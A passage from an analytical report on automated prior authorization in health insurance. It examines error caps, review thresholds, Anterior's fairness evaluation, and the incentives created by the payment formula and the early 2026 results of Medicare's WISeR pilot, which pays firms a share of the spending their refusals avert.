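A payer that does not want to put a price on harm can limit the errors directly, for example by requiring that no more than 5% of decisions be wrongful denials. Such a cap needs a stated denominator. Model A's ten wrongful denials are 1% of all requests, 1.2% of the requests that met the criteria and 6.7% of the denials, so the model meets a 5% cap under all but the last definition.

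*RetinaGuard* (2026), a paper on automated screening for eye disease, makes the same distinction between the error rate among the cases that software decides and those errors as a share of all cases. If software decides very few cases, it can get most of them wrong and its errors will still be a small share of all cases.

A payer can exploit the choice of denominator for its error rate. Suppose it wrongly denies 10 of 1,000 requests. If it starts requiring authorization for another 1,000 routine services and approves them all, wrongful denials fall from 1% of requests to 0.5%, but no patient is better off. Measuring errors as a share of denials avoids this, but the payer could lower that rate by counting duplicate or misdirected requests as correct denials.

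A cap on the number of errors also gives a refused blood test the same weight as a refused hospital stay. For financial fraud, Deng (2026) addresses this in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* by reporting both the number of errors and the errors weighted by transaction value. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes a limit on the average risk per automated case from a limit on the total risk. Under an average limit, total harm can keep growing as the payer automates more decisions. An overall cap lets a payer use up its whole allowance on one expensive service or one group of patients, so the payer needs a separate cap for each service and patient group.

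A payer could meet a cap on wrongful denials by approving everything, so that cap alone doesn't limit wrongful payments. Deng therefore uses two thresholds and two caps. Software approves transactions with fraud scores below the lower threshold, blocks those with scores above the upper one, and leaves the rest to analysts. The organization caps both fraud among the approved transactions and legitimate transactions among the blocked ones.

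To show that its error rate is within a cap, an organization needs to know the right answer in a random sample of automated cases. Deng proves that past results alone cannot guarantee the current error rate without some assumption about how quickly it changes. If the rate stays constant, the paper's statistical bound means that a payer that rereads 299 randomly chosen denials and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its denials are wrongful. For a 5% cap, 59 denials would be enough. Results from older audits need a margin for changes in the error rate, and Deng's method returns cases to people if the evidence is too weak.

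The same staff do the audits and the ordinary reviews. In Deng's simulations on three financial datasets, the method automated 67% to 84% of cases when error rates were assumed to be stable, but total human workload was still 24% to 46% of the case volume. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually added more work than they saved. A payer with an incentive to cheat could choose which files to audit itself, leave out those most likely to contain mistakes, and report a very low error rate.

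### Approving automatically and referring the rest

Many insurers describe a design in which software may approve a request but must send every other case to a clinician. This design suits jurisdictions that forbid software to issue denials on its own, and there is also an economic case for it. Suppose a clinician can settle any case correctly for $100. If the cost of a wrong decision includes harm to the patient, automatic approval is cheaper than review only when *p* is above 0.99, and automatic denial only when *p* is below 0.0025. Almost no request has a *p* that low, so a payer loses little by giving up automatic denial. But if the payer counts only its $500 appeal cost, automatic denial appears cheaper than review whenever *p* is below 0.20.

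Real reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore counts both the cost of reviewers' time and the errors that remain after their review. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) shows how to certify a maximum error rate for automatically approved data extracted from financial documents. In coverage review, such a guarantee would limit wrongful payments but not wrongful denials, which now all come from the clinicians' queue.

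A payer can still influence denials by changing how many requests reach that queue. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum investigated how this worked at EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary that reviews requests for insurers covering about 100 million people. EviCore's algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval but cannot deny one. Former employees said the company could increase denials by sending every request that scored below 95% to its nurses and doctors, or reduce them by lowering the cut-off to 75%, an adjustment some insiders called "the dial".

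Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests have an estimated chance of meeting the coverage criteria between 75% and 95%, with an average of 85%. If the estimates are accurate, raising the cut-off for automatic approval from 75% to 95% adds about 30 denials, all made during closer review and none by the software. If all 30 requests failed the criteria, the review prevented 30 wrongful payments.

Former employees told ProPublica that EviCore adjusted the algorithm's cut-off when the savings were too small to impress clients, and relaxed it when doctors or employers complained. These reasons are troubling because neither has anything to do with whether a request meets the criteria. Most of the people interviewed were anonymous, and Cigna replied that EviCore used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care". Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that raising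 or lowering the amount of manual review did not appear to violate any standards, though he found it troubling to tie a reviewer's pay to reduced claims.

### Letting reviewer capacity set the threshold

Sometimes the number of staff determines the threshold. *Using massive health insurance claims data to predict very high-cost claimants* (2019) models a care-management programme with places for 500 people. The researchers set the threshold at 93% because exactly 500 members scored above it, and 199 of them turned out to be very expensive patients. With 1,000 places, the threshold would have been lower for the same members.

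This is a sensible way to fill a fixed number of places, but it works less well for coverage. Suppose a payer's clinicians can read 200 files a day, so the payer sends them the 200 lowest-scoring requests and approves the rest. On a day with 300 weak requests, 100 are approved unread, and on a quiet day clinicians spend time on strong ones. The payer could keep the threshold fixed and let the extra files wait, but a long wait can do the same harm as a denial, and the wrongful-denial rate doesn't count it. The payer could also deny the requests its clinicians have no time to read, but then requests would be denied because of a staffing shortage.

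*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* looks for the threshold with the lowest expected cost, subject to an error cap for each group of cases and a limit on the share sent to human review. Sometimes no threshold satisfies both constraints. If a payer has to refer 40% of requests to stay under its error cap but has clinicians for only 20%, it must hire more clinicians, improve the model or loosen the cap. The payer also decides how many clinicians to employ, so it can create a shortage and then cite it as a reason to loosen the cap.

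### When only the likeliest diagnosis reaches the payer

A well-chosen threshold helps little if the number compared with it is wrong. Humpherys and Jones (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Risk* how this can happen when medical software passes on only the most likely diagnosis. In their invented example, a patient has chest discomfort and the doctor requests a CT scan of the blood vessels. The insurer covers the scan if the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%. A diagnostic model lists five possible causes.

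| Possible cause | Probability | 30-day risk with this cause | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroesophageal disease (such as acid reflux) | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
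| **Total** | **100%** | | **5.57%** |

Multiplying the probability of each cause by its risk and adding the results gives 5.57%, so the insurer should approve the scan. But if the request includes only the code for the most likely cause, the insurer's software looks up a risk of 0.1% and denies it. The diagnostic model was right that reflux was the most likely cause, but the 0.1% risk applies to people known to have reflux, and this patient had only a 52% chance of having it.

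Sending part of the list can be just as misleading. If the request includes only the two harmless causes and the insurer rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, the calculated risk is again 0.1%. If it includes only the three serious ones, the calculated risk is about 18%, so a doctor's office could also use selective coding to get a scan approved. Humpherys and Jones propose reporting the total probability of the unlisted causes. If the insurer knows that this is 30% and that those causes carry risks between 10% and 50%, it can calculate that the total risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%, and approve the scan without seeing the full list.

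Another rule in the example fails even with all the information. It covers the scan only if a serious cause is more likely than not, so it denies the request, because the three serious causes have a combined probability of 30%. By the cost formula, a cut-off of one half makes sense only if missing a torn aorta is no worse than paying for an unnecessary scan.

The weighted average assumes that the model's probabilities are right and that the risk attached to each diagnosis fits the patient. If the patient is unusually frail, the table may be wrong, and Humpherys and Jones show that the average can then do worse than a well-chosen single label. The probabilities can also be wrong when a model is used on a new population. In their second invented example, correcting a breast-imaging model for a clinic with more suspicious cases raises the estimated cancer risk for the same image from 2.5% to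 4.6%.

Humpherys and Jones tested none of this on real claims, and many coverage policies do not mention risk. Medicare's stimulator policy, for instance, lists findings and documents, so CMS would have to rewrite it before anyone could apply the calculation. Where a policy does depend on risk, Humpherys and Jones suggest counting how often the single label and the full list lead to different decisions. A payer could do this with past requests before relying on diagnosis codes, without waiting for patients' outcomes, but the count would not show which decisions were right.

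### Anterior's study of its own system

Evidence from working systems is scarce, but one vendor has published a fairly detailed evaluation. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) examined software that uses language models and structured rules to recommend either approval or escalation to a person, never denial. For 7,166 real cases under 27 coverage policies, they compared the software's recommendation with a registered nurse's decision based on the same records.

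| | Nurse approved | Nurse escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended approval | 2,901 cases (40.5%) | 230 cases (3.2%), counted as false approvals |
| Software recommended escalation | 203 cases (2.8%), counted as unnecessary escalations | 3,832 cases (53.5%) |

The overall error rate was 6.0%. The false-approval rate also depends on the denominator, since false approvals were 3.2% of all cases but 7.3% of the software's approvals.

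Selvaraj and colleagues examined whether the software made more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. They compared error rates instead of approval rates because medical criteria can legitimately differ by age or sex. They decided in advance to call two groups equivalent only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in their error rates (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) fell within a margin of five percentage points.

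| Comparison | Error rates | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Lower and higher economic status | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Non-white and white patients | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |

The results for sex and age are reassuring and held after the researchers adjusted for coverage policy. The result for economic status is less certain because the researchers inferred it from the type of insurance plan and had no usable information for most patients. Race was missing in 86.9% of cases, leaving only 164 non-white patients. The race interval in the table is just inside the margin, but the adjusted intervals extend beyond it, and Selvaraj and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

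Five points is a wide margin when the average error rate is six, because one group could have nearly twice the error rate of another and still count as equivalent. The sex and age intervals are much narrower than five points, so the margin matters most for race, where the data are weakest. The comparisons also combine two errors that affect patients differently. If the software escalated one group's good requests and approved the other group's weak ones, both groups could have the same error rate, but only the first would have to wait.

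All three researchers work for Anterior, and they chose the cases, the margin and the standard of correctness. Using nurses' decisions as the standard is practical, but any bias that the nurses and the software share would count as agreement. Anterior's software gives no probability scores, so outsiders cannot check its confidence or work out the relative weight it gives to wrongful approvals and unnecessary escalations. The study follows each case only as far as approval or escalation, so the published results do not show whether an unnecessary escalation led to an extra day's wait or a wrongful denial by the next reviewer.

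## Paying reviewers a share of the savings

A clinician who rereads an escalated request works under a contract that sets the payment for a refusal. In WISeR, the contract is between CMS and a technology firm, which earns money when a refusal stands and nothing when it approves a request.

### From the goal to the formula

CMS (2025) announced the pilot as a way to reduce fraud, waste and abuse in traditional Medicare. The firms were to make sure that the services Medicare pays for are "clinically appropriate, evidence-based" and within its existing rules. CMS also wanted to test paying the firms a share of the spending they averted, rather than an agreed price for their reviews.

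Nobody can count averted waste directly, so CMS needed an event it could find in its records. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) uses a request "that did not result in a paid claim". A request can end that way because the patient did not meet the criteria or because the surgeon's office gave up, and the claims data look the same in both cases.

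Version 4.0 of CMS's participant guide, dated May 2026, sets the firm's payment for each qualifying denial:

*payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier*

- The **regional benchmark** is the average amount Medicare paid in that state, over the previous 12 months, for an encounter that included the service. CMS counts most other items billed for the same day, adjusts for current local prices and leaves out the patient's share of the bill.
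- The **discount** is the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare denied in that state in 2025 for lack of medical necessity. It is meant to remove savings that Medicare would have made without the firm.
- The **payment rate** of 25% is the same for every service and state.
- The **quality multiplier** is 1.00, 0.95 or 0.90. It depends on the firm's quality score for the quarter, which is the points it earned as a percentage of the points available.

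When a firm refuses a prior authorization request, CMS bases the firm's pay on a benchmark that is an average, so the firm earns the same whether the surgeon's plan was unusually cheap or expensive. For pre-payment review, CMS instead uses what Medicare would have paid on the actual claim.

CMS pays a firm for a denial only if the denial lasts. If the same provider resubmits the request within 120 days and the firm approves it, the firm earns nothing for the original denial. CMS therefore waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling the account. CMS also withholds or recoups the fee if the provider delivers the service despite the denial, bills for it and wins an appeal. Since April 2026, a firm can approve part of a request and earn a fee for denying the rest.

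CMS did not name a rate in the June 2025 request for applications, and reports before the launch gave a range of 10% to 20%. On December 23, 2025, nine days before the pilot began, CMS reissued the participant guide to reflect an amended payment method. The guide's version history does not list the changes, so it is unclear whether the rate rose to 25% in that amendment. CMS had also planned to hold payments on resubmitted requests for up to a year and to adjust for quality annually, but it now calculates both quarterly.

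### What an extra denial is worth

For a service with a benchmark of $8,000, a 5% discount leaves $7,600, and a quarter of that is $1,900. At the rates in earlier reports, the firm would have received between $760 and $1,520.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment per lasting denial | Revenue from 1,000 | Revenue from 1,100 | Revenue from 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 1.00 | $1,900 | $1,900,000 | $2,090,000 | $2,470,000 |
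| 60–84% | 0.95 | $1,805 | $1,805,000 | $1,985,500 | $2,346,500 |
| Below 60% | 0.90 | $1,710 | $1,710,000 | $1,881,000 | $2,223,000 |

Suppose a firm with a top score and 1,000 lasting denials becomes less careful and issues 100 more. Its revenue still rises by $85,500 if its multiplier drops to 0.95, but falls by $19,000 if the multiplier drops to 0.90.

The break-even point is easy to derive. If lasting denials grow by a fraction *g* while the multiplier falls from 1 to *m*, revenue rises whenever (1 + *g*) × *m* > 1, which means

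*g* > 1/*m* − 1.

The break-even increase is 5.3% for a multiplier of 0.95 and 11.1% for a multiplier of 0.90. The benchmark, the discount and the 25% rate cancel out, so these percentages hold for every firm and service in the pilot.

The bands are also so wide that large changes in quality can leave a firm's payment unchanged. Under the formula, a firm's score can fall from perfect to 85% without reducing its payment, and once the score is below 60%, further declines don't reduce the payment either. A firm with 1,300 denials and the worst possible score would earn $323,000 more than it did with 1,000 denials and the best possible score.

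### Costs and sanctions outside the formula

These sums are revenue, and the firm has to pay its reviewers out of them. Software can approve a strong request for almost nothing, but a clinician must read every request that the firm refuses. If that reading costs $100 and rereading a resubmission costs another $100, each extra lasting denial costs the firm $200, which raises the break-even increases to 5.9% and 12.6%. The change is small because the fee is much larger than the cost of a review. The gap between them would be narrower for a cheap service, or if most refused requests were resubmitted several times.

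CMS can also impose sanctions that are not part of the formula. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists corrective action plans, withheld payments and termination. According to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), CMS required a corrective action plan from Virtix Health, the firm for Washington state, after the company missed the 72-hour limit for decisions. Hanson reports that CMS threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, the firm for Ohio, whose online portal was late.

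Termination could be a much stronger deterrent than the multiplier. Suppose the firm in the example makes a profit of $380,000 a quarter, a fifth of its revenue, and has eight quarters left on its contract. Losing the contract would cost it about $3 million, so an added 3% risk of termination would outweigh the $85,500 it gains from 100 more denials. But this deters the firm only if it believes CMS would end a contract over inaccurate denials. Both of the actions above were about lateness, which CMS can measure from a timestamp. A wrongful denial is harder to prove because someone has to reread the file.

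### What counts as savings

The fee is a good proxy if most denials that last are for care Medicare should not have paid for. The table shows six possible outcomes for one refused stimulator request, using the definitions in CMS's guide.

| What happens after the refusal | Firm's fee | Spending on care that Medicare avoids |
|---|---|---|
| The patient did not qualify and goes without the device | $1,900 | $8,000 |
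| The patient qualified, but the surgeon's office gives up | $1,900 | $8,000, by not paying for covered care |
| The same surgeon resubmits within 120 days and the firm approves | $0 | $0 |
| The same surgeon tries again after 120 days and the firm approves | $1,900 | $0 |
| A different surgeon sends a request and the firm approves | $1,900 | $0 |
| The patient has other treatment that costs Medicare $7,000 | $1,900 | $1,000 |

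The fourth and fifth endings follow from how CMS defines a resubmission, which must come from the same provider, for the same patient and service, within 120 days. Any other request counts as new, so approving it does not cancel the fee for the earlier refusal. Such cases may be rare, and abandoned requests are probably more common.

A firm can also earn a fee for a refusal over missing paperwork, because the guide's conditions for payment do not include the reason for the refusal. The firm keeps the fee unless the surgeon's office sends the missing page in time. In its description of the payment method, CMS refers to refusals of requests that do not meet coverage criteria. This wording does not clearly exclude clerical problems, because a file without the required report also fails to show that the patient meets the criteria.

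Something similar can happen after the service. CGS, the regional contractor for Ohio, sends providers a letter asking for records. In *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, CGS warns them not to use one version of that letter as a cover sheet, because Innovaccer cannot use it to match the records to the claim. If a provider does so, Medicare may deny the claim on the ground that no records arrived, and the provider has to appeal. Unless the appeal succeeds, such a denial seems to meet the guide's conditions for a fee.

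CMS does not subtract the cost of substitute care either. A patient who cannot have a stimulator may have surgery, more injections or years of pain medication. In the example, Medicare pays $1,900 to avoid an $8,000 bill, so it loses money overall if the substitute costs more than $6,100. In its request for applications, CMS mentioned tracking whether surgery or new prescriptions for pain drugs increase after refusals, but it would use the results to judge quality and would not adjust the estimated savings. The estimate can also be too low, because a patient who avoids an unnecessary operation also avoids its complications, and the firm gets no credit for preventing them.

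A less obvious flaw is that the discount assumes the regional contractor would have been no more likely to deny the claims the firm refuses than any others, which is hard to believe when both apply the same criteria. Suppose surgeons send 1,000 requests. The contractor would have denied 50 of the resulting claims, and the firm refuses 200 requests, including those 50. The firm has averted 150 payments that Medicare would otherwise have made. But CMS subtracts 5% of the 200 refusals instead of 5% of the 1,000 requests, so it credits the firm with the equivalent of 190. At $8,000 each, the extra 40 add $80,000 to the firm's fees.

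Some real savings earn the firm nothing. When a doctor learns the policy and stops requesting unsuitable stimulators, Medicare saves money, but the firm has no refusal to bill for. CMS requires the firms to educate doctors and suggest alternatives, so a firm that teaches well reduces its own income. The firm also earns no fees on providers it exempts from review. Even so, the Washington firm chose a looser exemption threshold than CMS required. This is some evidence that revenue alone does not drive its behaviour, although exemptions also save it the cost of reviewing.

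### CMS's defence of the design

CMS acknowledges the danger but argues in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the payment method "disincentivizes" inappropriate refusals. The table lists its reasons and the weakness each one leaves.

| Safeguard | CMS's defence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician review | A licensed clinician confirms that each refused request fails the criteria | The clinician works for the firm that earns the fee |
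| Audits and quality scores | Firms that decide inaccurately lose money | The formula takes away at most 10% |
| One payment per patient and service | Refusing repeatedly earns nothing extra, and the firm bears the cost of every resubmission | Doctors who give up impose no cost, and the limit lapses after 120 days |
| Recoupment | Firms cannot keep fees for denials that fail on appeal | The provider must deliver the service before anyone can appeal |
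| Termination | Firms with a high rate of inaccuracy may lose the contract | CMS has to find the inaccuracy and choose to act |

A firm that refuses a good request will often have to review it again when it is resubmitted, which costs more than approving it the first time. But the saving from avoiding a second review is small compared with the fee. With the $200 of review costs assumed above, the firm can expect to gain from a doubtful refusal unless the chance of reversal exceeds about 89%. A reviewing organisation's expected gain from a denial is *s*(1 − *q*)*C* − *a*, where *s* is about 0.24 for a WISeR firm with a full quality score.

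When a wrongful denial is reversed, recoupment takes back the firm's fee but adds no penalty. Suppose that resubmissions and appeals together reverse 10% of wrongful denials. Ignoring review costs, the firm keeps $1,900 on each of nine wrongful denials in ten and breaks even on the tenth. To cancel that profit, CMS would have to charge $17,100 for each reversal on top of taking back the fee. A lower charge would be enough if more patients and doctors contested denials.

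Much therefore depends on the quality score. CMS detailed it in a Data Reporting Guide, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. EFF says the guide covers both the audits and the quality metrics. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) notes that, under the guide, low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, as in the participant guide.

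CMS scores accuracy by auditing whether a firm's decisions match Medicare's coverage criteria. The request for applications lists other measures that CMS may include in the score, such as processing time, the outcomes of resubmissions and appeals, and the suitability of the firm's paperwork. CMS also proposes surveying doctors and patients about how easy the process was and how clearly the firm explained its decisions.

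Combining such measures in one percentage lets a firm make up for inaccuracy with speed or politeness. If accuracy were worth 15% of the points, a firm could score zero on accuracy and still receive full payment by scoring perfectly on the rest. If accuracy were worth 40%, the same firm would score 60% and lose 5% of its fees. A minimum accuracy score, separate from the total, would prevent this.

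A firm's accuracy score also depends on which decisions are audited. Suppose a firm approves 700 of 1,000 requests correctly and refuses 300, of which 60 met the criteria. An auditor who samples from all its decisions will find that about 94% were correct, while one who samples only refusals will find about 80%. If these percentages were used as its score, the firm would receive full payment under the first audit and 95% of it under the second, even though it wrongly refused the same 60 requests.

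CMS may also pay firms an advance of half their projected fees, aiming to do so within two months of the end of a quarter. It will not have the quality score by then, and some refusals will still be open to resubmission. It settles the difference later, so the advance helps a firm's cash flow without changing its final pay.

### Reviewers paid for their costs

Regional contractors are a useful comparison because they apply Medicare's rules but earn nothing from denials. They already handle prior authorization for some hospital outpatient services. *Is WISeR Wise?*, by the consulting firm PYA, reports that they approved just under 75% of the 207,000 requests they received in the 2023 fiscal year, and that an audit found their reviews 99% accurate. Since reviewers with no financial stake still turned down about a quarter of requests, a high denial rate alone doesn't show that a fee has distorted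 anyone's judgement.

The older programme also seems to have saved money. In its request for applications, CMS credits the programme with helping to reduce Medicare spending on five kinds of outpatient service, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment. That spending fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. The pandemic came between those dates, so prior authorization may not explain the whole decline. An evaluation of a similar programme for recurring ambulance rides found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. CMS cites these results in favour of prior authorization, and they are also evidence that it can cut spending when reviewers get no share of the savings.

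The argument for paying reviewers a share of the savings is that it moves financial risk from CMS to the firm and gives the firm a reason to look harder for waste. CMS pays nothing if the firm's reviews find nothing to refuse, and the firm pays to build the software. A contractor whose costs are reimbursed has less reason to keep them down or to look harder. CMS must also decide how many reviews to buy, and it has bought few in traditional Medicare. If WISeR's 13 services include a great deal of waste, a firm with money at stake will probably find more of it. The firm will also have a financial reason to refuse doubtful cases.

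In a decision that Senator Ron Wyden had printed in the Congressional Record (2026), GAO observed that the regional contractors still approve or deny claims under WISeR but must follow the firms' determinations. As a result, no one without a stake in the fee reviews a firm's refusal before Medicare denies the claim.

### Recovery Audit Contractors

Medicare had tried contingency fees before, with Recovery Audit Contractors, which look for mistakes in claims that Medicare has already paid. Congress ordered a trial of the programme in 2003 and made it permanent in 2006. The contractors receive a percentage of the amounts they correct, which ranged from 9% to 12.5% in the first national contracts.

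The contractors also earn a fee when they find that Medicare paid a hospital or doctor too little. By contrast, a firm under WISeR earns nothing for establishing that a patient qualifies. Even with fees for both kinds of error, the contractors collected about $3.65 billion in overpayments in the 2013 fiscal year and returned about $102 million in underpayments. Providers have a strong incentive to bill for all they can, so a large imbalance is expected, and these totals do not show whether the contractors searched equally hard for both kinds of error.

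The fee influenced which claims the contractors examined. Congress's auditors found in 2016 that the contractors had concentrated on inpatient hospital claims, where each error is worth more, although CMS expected them to review every type of claim. WISeR limits this problem by giving each firm a fixed list of services, but a firm could still scrutinize requests for the expensive ones more closely.

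The health department's inspector general reported in 2013 that providers had appealed only 6% of the overpayments that the contractors identified in 2010 and 2011, and that 44% of those appeals succeeded. This means that less than 3% of all findings were reversed. Neither the 44% nor the 3% is an error rate, because providers choose which findings to contest and nobody knows how many of the uncontested ones were wrong.

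Appeals later grew so numerous that Medicare's judges could not keep up. In 2014 CMS offered hospitals 68% of the value of certain disputed claims if they dropped their appeals. The hospitals had lawyers and billing departments, and they had already delivered the care in dispute. A WISeR patient who has been refused a stimulator is in a weaker position and still needs a way to pay for the operation.

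CMS tightened the contractors' terms over time. During the trial they had to return a fee only if they lost at the first level of appeal, but in the permanent programme they must return it after a loss at any level. CMS later delayed their fees until the second level of appeal was over. It also required them to maintain an accuracy rate of at least 95% and to lose fewer than 10% of first-level appeals.

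A contractor that misses the accuracy standard is allowed to request fewer medical records, which limits how many overpayments it can find. In WISeR, a low quality score reduces what the firm is paid for each denial but doesn't limit the number of denials. The firm in the worked example could offset its 5% payment cut with 53 more denials. If CMS had instead limited how many requests the firm could review, the firm could not have made up the loss by denying more of them.

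## Results of Medicare's WISeR pilot in 2026

Under this formula, a firm can profit from denying too many requests, but only a record of its decisions could show whether it did. CMS has been slow to publish such records. In June 2026, House Democrats complained that the agency had released no comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from documents that EFF obtained through its lawsuit and published in September and October. These documents mainly cover the first three months.

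### Approvals and denials

According to EFF, two firms together denied more than 20,000 requests in those three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more requests than it approved. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) cites the same release but puts two firms' denials at 5,944. Neither account explains the difference. EFF's figure is probably better because EFF published the records and cites the page, but the gap is too large to calculate a precise denial rate from either figure.

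Virtix's denial rate of more than half is high by any available comparison. Private insurers' denial rates ranged from 2% to 25% in 2025, according to *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026), and Medicare's regional contractors turned down about a quarter of the outpatient requests they reviewed. But those reviewers were looking at other services, and CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse. Yaver (2026) opposes the pilot in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but explains that traditional Medicare pays for each service and so can encourage doctors to order more, which is the reasoning behind the pilot. If 60% of the requests for a service failed the criteria, a careful reviewer with no stake in the result would refuse 60%. Virtix's rate is therefore a good reason to recheck its refusals, but it can't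 show how many were wrong.

The Texas figures are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on when physicians reviewed the requests. *Tech "Doctors" Coming Soon*, a blog post that credits the Washington Post, reports that about 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. For every 100 requests, then, physicians reversed about 22 of the 38 initial refusals. If they did so before the firm replied, as PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes, doctors' offices saw only 16% of requests refused. If the review came after a refusal letter, the offices saw 38% refused. In either case, Cohere Health, the Texas firm, would normally have earned no fee on the requests that physicians later approved.

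Innovaccer planned to approve every request in Ohio automatically. About a month before the launch, it warned CMS that its software would lack some functions and had not been fully tested. According to EFF's records, the company blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and a lack of time to test with doctors' offices. Innovaccer wrote that because CMS would not postpone the start, "auto-affirming is the only path available". A status report from April still listed unfinished features.

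### Delays and CMS's letters

EFF found that firms missed the 72-hour limit on a significant number of requests, one of which went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors can wait longer than 72 hours even when a firm meets the limit, because CMS does not count the time a regional contractor takes to forward the request and return the decision.

Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six firms. Hanson describes the letters and the replies in EFF's October release.

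| Date | Firm | CMS's complaint | Firm's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases still lacked a decision letter, some after 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| February 20 | Innovaccer, Ohio | Its portal, due on January 5, had also missed an extended deadline of February 5 | None in the release |
| February 27 | Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters, and its process for complaints might be inadequate | Said it joined about a month late, the faults were technical, and it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
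| March 17 | Virtix, Washington | Letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |

Only the letter to Virtix questioned the refusals themselves. Virtix told The Spokesman-Review that it uses AI only to approve requests, that a board-certified physician takes part in every refusal, and that clinicians monitor the software's accuracy. CMS similarly says that licensed clinicians decide every recommendation against payment, but EFF doubts that they have enough time and authority to overrule the software, according to the Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). Both replies respond to the charge that a machine is denying care on its own, but neither addresses whether the clinicians applied the criteria correctly.

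OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that authorizations at University of Washington Medicine's four hospitals took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three. In an April survey of 16 hospitals by Washington's state hospital association, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish, according to Hanson. The sample is small and hospitals have an interest in the outcome, but CMS's own letters make the complaints more credible. In Ohio, doctors' offices responding to a feedback survey described patients crying in pain while they waited.

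Patients can be worse off without being refused, and a table of approvals and denials would not show it. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every quarter. In February he arrived to learn that he now needed approval. He went home and returned about a month later for the injection, driving ten hours in total.

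### Incentives, a rushed launch or the criteria

Kevin Mehta, a health-technology consultant, told Think Global Health that WISeR was "a procedurally weak experiment with a structurally biased compensation design". The weak procedure and the biased compensation are separate faults, and the coverage criteria could be a third. Each would show up somewhat differently in the pilot's results.

| Explanation | Where the harm should appear | How it should change |
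|---|---|---|
| Payment incentive | In refusals, especially of doubtful requests for expensive services | Persists while the formula stays the same |
| Rushed launch | In approvals as well as refusals, and most at the least prepared firms | Fades as firms finish their software and train staff |
| Strict criteria | In refusals of the same kinds of request at every firm that applies the rule | Persists until CMS changes the rule or doctors stop asking |
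| Unclear criteria | In refusals that doctors can reverse by sending more records | Fades as doctors learn what to send |

The delays mostly look like the result of a rushed launch. The firms earn fees for refusals, so they had little to gain from leaving letters unsent, and Innovaccer would have earned nothing from its plan to approve everything. Washington's state medical association, WSMA (2026), told CMS that some practices had valid approvals and still could not get paid. OPB describes a Virtix portal designed for individuals, so colleagues could not follow up on a hospital employee's requests when that person was off sick. Virtix Health later improved the portal, which now fills in resubmissions automatically. Incentives may still have had some influence, since a doctor who can't work the portal is more likely to abandon a refused request. The firm then keeps its fee, which gives it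 less reason to fix the portal quickly.

It is much harder to explain why Virtix refused so many requests. All six firms earn a share of the savings from refusals, so that incentive alone can't explain why the refusal rate was above 50% in Washington but perhaps 16% in Texas. The incentive could still have raised both rates, and the firms may have responded to it differently. They also reviewed different requests, partly under different local coverage policies.

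Some evidence also points to the criteria. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) notes that CMS withdrew new local policies on skin substitutes, which are products for treating chronic wounds, in late December, days before they were due to take effect. CMS's manual for stimulators also contains wording that contradicts its own refusal codes. In June, Virtix began exempting providers who had won approval for at least 80% of their requests, so some Washington doctors did well at a firm that had refused more than half of the requests it received early in the year. These doctors may have learned the paperwork or chosen patients more carefully. Indiscriminate refusals would probably not have left many doctors above 80%, but Virtix's announcement doesn't give the number exempted.

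Two kinds of data would help separate the explanations. If CMS published refusals by reason and by the size of the fee, outsiders could check whether firms refused similar requests more often when a refusal earned them more. Rereading a random sample of refusals would show how many were wrong. EFF's list of the main released records includes instructions for such audits but no audit results.

### Fewer procedures

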